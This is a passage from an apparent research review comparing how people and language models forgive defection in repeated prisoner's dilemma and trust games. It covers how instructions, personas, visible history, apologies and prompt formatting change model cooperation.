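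| Die, 1/2 chance | 27.4% | 38.4% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Die, 3/4 chance | 37.6% | 37.8% | 98.7% | 0.8% |

In the last row, the models' average almost exactly matches the human rate, but only because the models' high and low cooperation rates offset each other. GPT-4o, at 36.6%, was the only model close to the human rate. The two Claude models cooperated much more, and the other three much less.

Zheng and colleagues did not report forgiveness, but Claude 3.5's must have been extremely high. Each session split 24 agents, four copies of each model, into two groups, and each agent played every agent in the other group once, so at most half of Claude 3.5's games in any condition could have been against copies of itself. When the chance of another round was 3/4, the other five models cooperated in 1% to 66% of rounds. Claude 3.5 almost never defected, so it must have answered nearly all of their defections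 with cooperation.

People can't have been nearly as forgiving in that condition. They defected in 62% of rounds, and if they had forgiven almost all of those defections, they would have cooperated much more than 38% of the time. Claude 3.5 was therefore more forgiving than people, which makes it excessively forgiving in the first sense. It was also excessively forgiving in the second sense, because a constant defector would have earned close to 100 points a round against it, compared with 65 for cooperating.

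This forgiveness depended on how the prompt described the length of the game. Claude 3.5 cooperated in only 37.5% of ordinary one-round games, but it cooperated in every round when the prompt included a die roll that could never extend the game, although the incentives were identical. People rarely cooperated in either version, and their rates were about the same in both.

### People against GPT-5.2

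*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. In the study, 234 people at two British universities each played seven games, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Players earned 30 points each for mutual cooperation, 37 for defecting on a cooperator, 17 each for mutual defection and none for cooperating with a defector. Three groups knowingly played against GPT-5.2, which kept no memory from one game to the next. One of these groups couldn't communicate with it, one chatted with it before each game, and one chatted with it before every round. A fourth group played against other people and chatted before every round.

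Participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat and 85% with repeated chat. They cooperated with a human partner in 76% of rounds with repeated chat.

Anwar and Georgalos estimated the share of players who followed each of six strategies. In one of these, here called two-round punishment, a player responds to a defection by defecting twice and then cooperating again.

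| Strategy | People against GPT-5.2, no chat | People against GPT-5.2, repeated chat | People against people, repeated chat | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, repeated chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 6% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 40% | 15% | 0% | 23% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 0% | 40% | 90% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 12% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5% | 21% | 8% | 0% | 12% |
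| Two-round punishment | 0% | 21% | 5% | 2% | 0% |

They conclude that people who can talk before every round reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2. The conclusion about GPT-5.2 is uncertain, because always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce the same moves until somebody defects. In the games against GPT-5.2 with repeated chat, only 16% of rounds came after a defection.

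Without chat, GPT-5.2 retaliated almost every time a participant defected, and it kept defecting for 2.4 rounds on average. People retaliated in 32% to 72% of cases, depending on the condition, and kept defecting for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average. By the first meaning of excess, GPT-5.2 was therefore less forgiving than people.

The difference in how often each side retaliated is better evidence than the difference in how long their punishments lasted. GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat and many participants never stopped defecting, so its long punishments may only reflect persistent opponents. People rarely faced such an opponent. GPT-5.2 seldom defected except in response to a defection, so some participants who cooperated after it defected may have been making amends for their own defection rather than forgiving GPT-5.2's.

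### More lenient after talking

GPT-5.2 was much more forgiving when it chatted before every round. Anwar and Georgalos examined 108 cases in this condition in which a player whose partner had just defected threatened to punish defection. The player then defected in only half of them.

Nearly all the threats behind this finding came from GPT-5.2, although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding about the participants. GPT-5.2 made 544 of the 558 threats in this condition, and people made the other 14. At least 94 of the 108 cases must therefore have involved threats by GPT-5.2, and in those it forgave between 43% and 57% of defections.

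That is close to the rate above which constant defection earns more than steady cooperation. An average game lasts five rounds, so steady cooperation earns an expected 150 points. A constant defector earns 37 points in the first round and an average of 17 + 20q in each later one, for an expected total of 105 + 80q, which exceeds 150 when q is above 0.56. GPT-5.2 may have forgiven less often when it had made no threat, and it may have cooperated because its partner had just promised to stop defecting.

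### Do people take advantage of cooperative machines?

In games without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation at least 98% of the time. Cooperation still broke down in 64% of games, and the human player defected first in 99.6% of those. Participants gained little by defecting first. Against tit-for-tat, a constant defector would earn an expected 105 points a game instead of 150. Both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three, which suggests that some participants learned this, although the later games were also shorter.

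A player may defect first out of greed or out of fear that its partner will defect. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, separated these motives with a one-off trust game. The first player could cooperate or end the game. If it cooperated, the second player chose between 70 points each and 100 for itself with nothing for its partner. The second player knew that its partner had already cooperated, so it had no reason to fear defection.

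Karpus and colleagues compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in an earlier American experiment, who had played either this game or a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The artificial partner was a program that cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

| Game and country | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
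| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The Americans exploited the agent much more readily than people. Low expectations don't explain this, since 83% of those in the second player's role had predicted that the agent would cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who exploited an agent rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 2.5 in Japan. In Japan, the differences between human and artificial partners were small enough to be due to chance.

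Other experiments have had mixed results. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* that, in all five games they tested, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, however, only about 10% to 20% of participants in the prisoner's dilemma defected on a partner they expected to cooperate, whether they believed that partner was a person or an AI.

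An opponent's label alone can modestly affect how often people cooperate. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three 50-round games at the standard payoffs. All three opponents were GPT-4 Turbo, but the researchers described one as a person, one as a rule-based program and one as a language model. People cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed person and about 48% with each of the others.

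Jiang and colleagues also tried to measure how readily people restored cooperation after a breakdown, and they interpret the results as showing more tolerance toward the supposedly human opponent. But their measure counts the opponent's cooperative moves before mutual cooperation resumed, so a high score could equally mean that the participant ignored more of the opponent's attempts to cooperate. The individual moves would be more useful because they would give forgiveness rates for both people and GPT-4 Turbo in the same games, under the payoffs for which the limit of one third applies.

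These experiments matter because people must be willing, as well as able, to exploit a forgiving model. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that exploitation could become normal if regulation required AI systems to cooperate with every user. It cites a simulation in which a population became less cooperative when the artificial agents around it seemed cooperative enough. None of the one-off games shows how long people would keep exploiting a partner that retaliates, and participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment appear to have exploited their partners less as they gained experience.

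### The missing test

None of these experiments tested people and language models against the same scheduled defector in a prisoner's dilemma. Fontana and colleagues compared the two only indirectly, and Singh and colleagues tested only ten people.

*The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* provides a precedent for the human side of such a test. People played repeated trust games against an algorithm that cooperated 75% of the time in one session and 25% in another. Those opponents resemble the random ones that Llama 2 faced, though the game was different.

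A direct test would use the standard payoffs and have every player face one opponent that defects every fourth round and another that alternates between cooperating and defecting. Researchers would count cooperation after a betrayal separately from cooperation after mutual defection. They could then check the model against both meanings of excess.

Such a test would need many games. In 100 rounds, an opponent that defects every fourth round gives a player only 24 chances to forgive, because no round follows the last defection. If a model forgave half the time, the margin of error from one game would be about 20 percentage points either way, too wide to show confidently whether its true rate was above one third. The instructions would also have to describe the opponent to people and models in the same words, since people in several of these experiments treated a partner differently when they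 believed it was a machine.

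## Whether instructions, history and messages restore reciprocity

Someone who deploys a model as an agent can change how often it forgives by changing its instructions, how much of the game's history it sees, or whether it can exchange messages with its partner. Restoring reciprocity is harder, because the model has to punish defection and still cooperate with cooperative partners. Most instructions that researchers have tried made models either hostile toward everyone or generous toward everyone.

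### Nine one-sentence instructions

A single sentence in the prompt can change how a model responds to defection. GPT-4 began to cooperate again after a defection when Akata and colleagues told it that players can make mistakes. Pal and colleagues tested such sentences more systematically by repeating their original experiment on the same five models with one of nine sentences added to the prompt. Four of the sentences encouraged competition, four encouraged some kind of altruism, and one, "Play like a pro", was neutral.

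The table shows the points per round that a steady cooperator and a constant defector would each earn against a model in a very long game, calculated from the strategies that Pal and colleagues recovered. Each cell lists the cooperator's points first. Against a reciprocal model, the cooperator earns clearly more than the defector.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
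|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 3.00 | 3 / 2.18 | 3 / 1.00 | 3 / 3.00 | 3 / 2.72 |
| Try to get more points than the other agent. | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 3 / 1.08 |
| Exploit the other agent as much as possible. | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 |
| Maximize your own number of points. | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 3 / 2.73 | 3 / 1.00 |
| Think about winning. | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.15 | 0 / 1.00 | 3 / 2.10 | 3 / 1.00 |
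| Play like a pro. | 3 / 3.00 | 3 / 1.97 | 2.94 / 1.43 | 3 / 2.98 | 3 / 1.00 |
| Accumulate many points, but do not exploit. | 3 / 5.00 | 3 / 3.04 | 3 / 5.00 | 3 / 3.86 | 3 / 3.08 |
| Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare. | 3 / 3.00 | 3 / 4.33 | 3 / 3.70 | 3 / 3.00 | 3 / 3.00 |
| Think about fair outcomes. | 3 / 3.00 | 3 / 4.85 | 3 / 3.06 | 3 / 3.02 | 3 / 3.00 |
| Be a saint. | 3 / 5.00 | 3 / 5.00 | 3 / 5.00 | 3 / 5.00 | 3 / 3.00 |

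When told to "exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models always defected, except that GPT-5 and Llama sometimes cooperated in the first round. The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" is closer to what a deployer might write, and it made Claude defect in every situation. Gemini and GPT-4o cooperated after mutual cooperation in 12 and 15 of 50 answers respectively, but they always defected in the first round and after every other outcome, so they would never reach mutual cooperation. Two copies of any of these three models playing each other would each earn 1 point per round instead of 3.

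The same sentence made GPT-5 and Llama stricter, but neither stopped cooperating altogether. GPT-5 still always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but its cooperation rate after mutual defection fell from 100% to 76%. Llama switched to grim trigger.

None of the nine sentences produced clear reciprocity in all five models. "Play like a pro" came closest: with it, every model cooperated after mutual cooperation, and none cooperated right after a betrayal. But a constant defector would still earn about as much as a cooperator against Claude and GPT-5. No sentence made cooperating with Claude more profitable than constantly defecting against it.

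In the original experiment, Llama was the only model that forgave betrayals, which it did 26% of the time. All nine sentences lowered that rate to 8% or less, and "Be a saint" lowered it to zero. Mentioning that the game might stop had also lowered it to zero. Llama's forgiveness may therefore depend more on whether the prompt contains an extra sentence than on what that sentence means. Pal and colleagues tested the sentences only with a one-round history, not with the two-round history that had made Llama much more forgiving.

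### Altruism without protection

Under the four altruistic sentences, every model cooperated in the first round, after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection. The models differed mainly in how often they cooperated right after a betrayal:

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not exploit | 100% | 4% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| The other's welfare | 0% | 80% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
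| Fair outcomes | 0% | 96% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Be a saint | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

When told not to exploit others, Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in every situation, even though a model can follow that instruction and still defend itself. The instruction to think about fair outcomes had almost opposite effects on Gemini, which forgave nearly every betrayal, and Claude, which forgave none.

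Because these models always cooperated after mutual defection, forgiving betrayals at all would let a constant defector score more than a steady cooperator. If such a model forgives a betrayal by cooperating in the next round with probability q, a constant defector averages 1 + 4/(2 − q) points a round, which equals the 3 points from steady cooperation only when q is zero.

None of the nine sentences described reciprocity itself. A deployer could instead tell the model to copy its partner's last move. Piche and colleagues wrote similar tit-for-tat instructions as an alternative to training.

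Researchers can also steer a model without changing its prompt. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, altered the internal activity of a small Gemma model along a direction associated with "sacrifice". The model's probability of defecting, averaged over 64 possible histories, was 22% or 69%, depending on the sign of the change. A shift in this average doesn't by itself make cooperation depend on the partner's behavior.

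### Personas

A persona prompt describes a character for the model to play. *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2024) treats short descriptions like these as genes. Llama 2 chose moves according to each description, and descriptions that earned more points spread through the population. According to Pal and colleagues, the population often became stuck in defection, but cooperative descriptions kept re-emerging.

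Pal and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Phelps and Russell in which GPT-3.5 played 15 personas, ranging from altruistic to competitive, against a constant cooperator, a constant defector and two versions of tit-for-tat. It cooperated most with the altruistic personas and least with the competitive ones. With the altruistic and cooperative personas, it also responded to what its opponent did. This suggests that a cooperative persona does not necessarily make GPT-3.5 unconditionally generous.

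Later evidence comes mostly from friendlier games. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, four small open models each played 20 characters in 15-round games with GPT-4.1 mini at the standard payoffs, and the players talked before each choice. Characters defined by trust or duty cooperated most consistently, while the two analytical characters were more likely to exploit their partner.

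Phi-4 and Ministral 3B cooperated throughout most games, whereas two Gemma models varied more. One character, Hugo, retaliates if betrayed, which is close to an instruction to reciprocate. But both players cooperated in about 74% of all rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%, so the characters had few betrayals to respond to.

Making a persona more agreeable may increase the risk of exploitation. The same paper cites an experiment by Sakai and colleagues in which an agreeable personality could lead GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

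### How much history a schedule requires

A model needs only the last round to play tit-for-tat, but it needs more history to recognise scheduled defection. Suppose an opponent defects every kth round. When the next defection is due, the previous ones are k, 2k and 3k rounds back. The model therefore needs 2k rounds of history to cover two defections, and 3k to check that the gap between them repeats. If it is given the schedule, k − 1 rounds are enough to tell whether a defection is due.

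| Opponent defects | Rounds needed if the model knows the schedule | Rounds needed to see two defections | Rounds needed to see the gap repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second round | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Every fourth round | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Every tenth round | 9 | 20 | 30 |

The ten-round window that Fontana and colleagues used is long enough to reveal a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting. If defections are separated by four-round gaps, however, the window is too short to show the gap repeating by the time the next defection is due. Even with enough history, the model has to work out whether its own moves affect its partner. Cooperating may stop a partner that defects in response to the model, but it won't stop one that defects on a schedule.

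A longer history is also more likely to include an old accidental defection. Suppose each player defects by mistake in 1% of rounds and neither retaliates. A two-round history then contains a defection about 4% of the time, a ten-round history 18% and an 80-round history 80%. A model that sees 80 rounds and becomes suspicious at any defection would rarely trust even a well-meaning partner.

### When a longer history reduces cooperation

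In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds seven open models could see, from 0 to 80. Copies of the same model played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a traveler's dilemma or a trust game for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the models in the prompt that another round was very likely and that long-term rewards mattered.

Cooperation declined as the history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or higher at every length. Some of the declines were steep:

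| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods game | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

The prisoner's dilemma was an exception for most models. Liu and colleagues describe six of the seven models as consistently cooperative in this game, although they later say that one of those six, Mistral 7B, lost cooperation in all four games.

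To separate the effect of the prompt's length from that of its content, the researchers replaced the real history with invented cooperative moves and kept the length the same. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the record of past defections was an important cause of the decline. Cooperation also tended to decline less when the models didn't write out their reasoning before moving.

These results concern lost cooperation between copies of a model, not resistance to an exploiter, and remedies for one problem could worsen the other. For example, invented cooperative records would hide a real defector. Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. This raised its cooperation rate by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game, when it was given an 80-round history. It then almost always cooperated in three games, including the prisoner's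 dilemma. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate regardless of what its partner does.

With a longer history, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated less with a partner that may have been willing to cooperate, but a longer history can also have the opposite effect. When Fontana and colleagues showed Llama 2 the full history, it went back to cooperating with a partner that always defected.

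### Erasing a defector's record

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested whether history helps models against an opponent that always defects. GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash played 20 rounds at the standard payoffs, with or without a record of earlier rounds.

Against an opponent that always defected, the models cooperated in 34% of the first 14 rounds without a record and 17% with one. The models with a record always cooperated in the opening round, when there was no defection to forgive. Excluding that round, their forgiveness rate was about 10%. A constant defector would earn about 1.4 points a round against models that forgive this often, far less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation.

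Monoli and colleagues report a forgiveness rate of 8.3% for this period, but the rate measures how often a model returned to cooperation after its own defection. It also combines models with and without a record.

After round 14, the researchers deleted the opponent's defections from the record or cut the record to the last three or seven rounds. They expected cooperation to return, but it fell by an average of 5.5 percentage points, about as much as in the control games (5.4 points), where they changed nothing. The small difference gives little support to their conclusion that erasing history made the collapse of cooperation worse. Part of the decline comes from the cooperative opening round, which raises the average for the earlier period.

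Some models also wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in the prompt after the researchers edited the history. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points in games with these reflections and by 2.7 points in the others. Monoli and colleagues suggest that the models kept following their earlier reasons for defecting. But the gap was similar in the control games, so reflection may just have made the models defect more as the game went on, which was the right response to this opponent.

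### Apologies and compensation

Messages could support reciprocity if they helped a model tell a partner that will return to cooperation from one that will defect again. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested what models do after apologies. They gave two copies of a model an invented outcome of a previous round. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's message and chose its next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points.

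An apology from the victim was a poor sign of forgiveness. When one copy of Mistral Large 3 had cooperated and the other had defected, the copy that had cooperated apologised in all 30 trials that included no earlier history. Both copies then defected every time, so the model's forgiveness rate was zero despite its apologies.

The other models often did forgive. The table shows how often an agent cooperated in the round after its partner had betrayed it.

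| Model | After an apology without compensation (first experiment) | All betrayals when compensation was possible | Betrayals followed by compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 58 of 60 | 29 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 32 of 60 | 6 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 21 of 60 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 1 of 60 | 1 of 30 |

Except for Mistral's, these rates are far higher than those Affonso measured for slightly older models, such as 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The experiments differed in several ways, and Ufeoshi and colleagues did not test a version without an apology stage, so messages may not explain the whole gap. But GPT-5.2 also became more lenient when it could talk with its human partners.

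Whether such forgiveness is excessive depends on the payoffs. In one version of the game, each player received 2 penalty points for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received none and the other player received 10. Against an agent that always rewards cooperation, constant defection gives an opponent fewer penalty points than constant cooperation if the agent forgives more than two thirds of defections. After an apology that carried no penalty, GPT-5.5's forgiveness rate was almost exactly at this limit and Claude's was above it. In the harshest version, constant defection is better for the opponent when the rate exceeds 37.5%, and alternating between cooperation and defection is better at any rate above zero. These comparisons are approximate because the reported rates combine three sets of payoffs.

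Compensation can make forgiveness safer. When GPT-5.5 compensated a partner it had betrayed, it took over an average of 4.4 of the partner's penalty points. With the payoffs just described, a betrayal saves the defector only 2 points compared with mutual cooperation, so taking over that many would leave it worse off. Gemini came closest to making forgiveness conditional on compensation. It forgave all 8 betrayals that its partner compensated, but only 4 of the 22 followed by an apology alone.

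Compensation had no such benefit for Claude. Mutual cooperation followed in 3 of 14 trials with compensation and 9 of 16 without. Claude sometimes described the defecting option as cooperation, so confusion about the labels may explain some of its moves.

The agents chose whether to pay, so these comparisons don't establish that payment caused forgiveness. Because each trial ended after one more move, the experiment also doesn't show how soon a model would stop accepting apologies from an exploiter who repeatedly apologised and defected.

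### Wording can matter as much as the remedy

A prompt that seems to restore reciprocity might do so because of its layout. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, which extends a position paper from May 2026, tested this in ten-round games at the standard payoffs. The researchers used a persona that told the model to maximise its long-term payoff and look for exploitable patterns in its opponent's behaviour, and wrote it as prose, a bulleted list and a table. In separate tests, they changed the description of the game or the layout of the history.

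Each model played four fixed opponents and a copy of itself. The table shows the largest change in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. The number before the slash is the average change against the fixed opponents, and the number after it is the change against a copy.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 58.9 / 75.2 | 42.9 / 77.7 | 7.4 / 36.0 | 10.1 / 7.7 |
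| Description of the game | 24.3 / 19.3 | 11.2 / 3.3 | 2.5 / 9.0 | 8.7 / 8.8 |
| Layout of the history | 5.2 / 6.2 | 11.4 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 13.8 | 1.9 / 1.0 |

None of Pal and colleagues' sentences lowered Llama's forgiveness after a betrayal by more than 26 points. Reformatting the persona had a larger effect on GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku in the audit. The audit counted all cooperative moves, not only those after a betrayal, but an effect that large could easily hide a remedy's effect or be mistaken for one. The history's layout mattered much less, and DeepSeek was fairly stable throughout.

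Testing a prompt only between copies of a model can miss large effects. Changing GPT-5.2's persona from prose to a table shifted its cooperation with a copy by only 1.2 points, but shifted its cooperation with the fixed opponents by an average of 58.9 points.

However, that average does not reflect the direction of the change. Cooperating less with a constant defector counts the same as cooperating less with a constant cooperator, although only less cooperation with the defector would help restore reciprocity.

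One description of the game was also misleading because it called cooperation safer and defection riskier, although a defector always earns at least 1 point and a cooperator can earn nothing. The description's effects therefore can't be attributed to wording alone.

### What the instructions would do against an alternator

None of these studies tested a prompt against an opponent that defects at regular intervals and cooperates in between. The nearest substitutes are the random players and constant defectors. The strategies that Pal and colleagues recovered allow a prediction for an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting.

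With "Play like a pro", an alternator would earn between 0.5 and 2.3 points a round, depending on the model, so steady cooperation would earn more against all five. With the altruistic sentences, alternating would beat steady cooperation in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and sentence: three of the four sentences each for Gemini and GPT-4o, two each for Claude and GPT-5, and none for Llama. Under "Be a saint", an alternator would earn 4 points a round from every model except Llama.

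These predictions apply to models that see only the previous round, which is not enough to show that an opponent is alternating between cooperation and defection. A longer history might help a model recognise this pattern and stop forgiving the opponent, but it could also make the model more forgiving, as it did with Llama.
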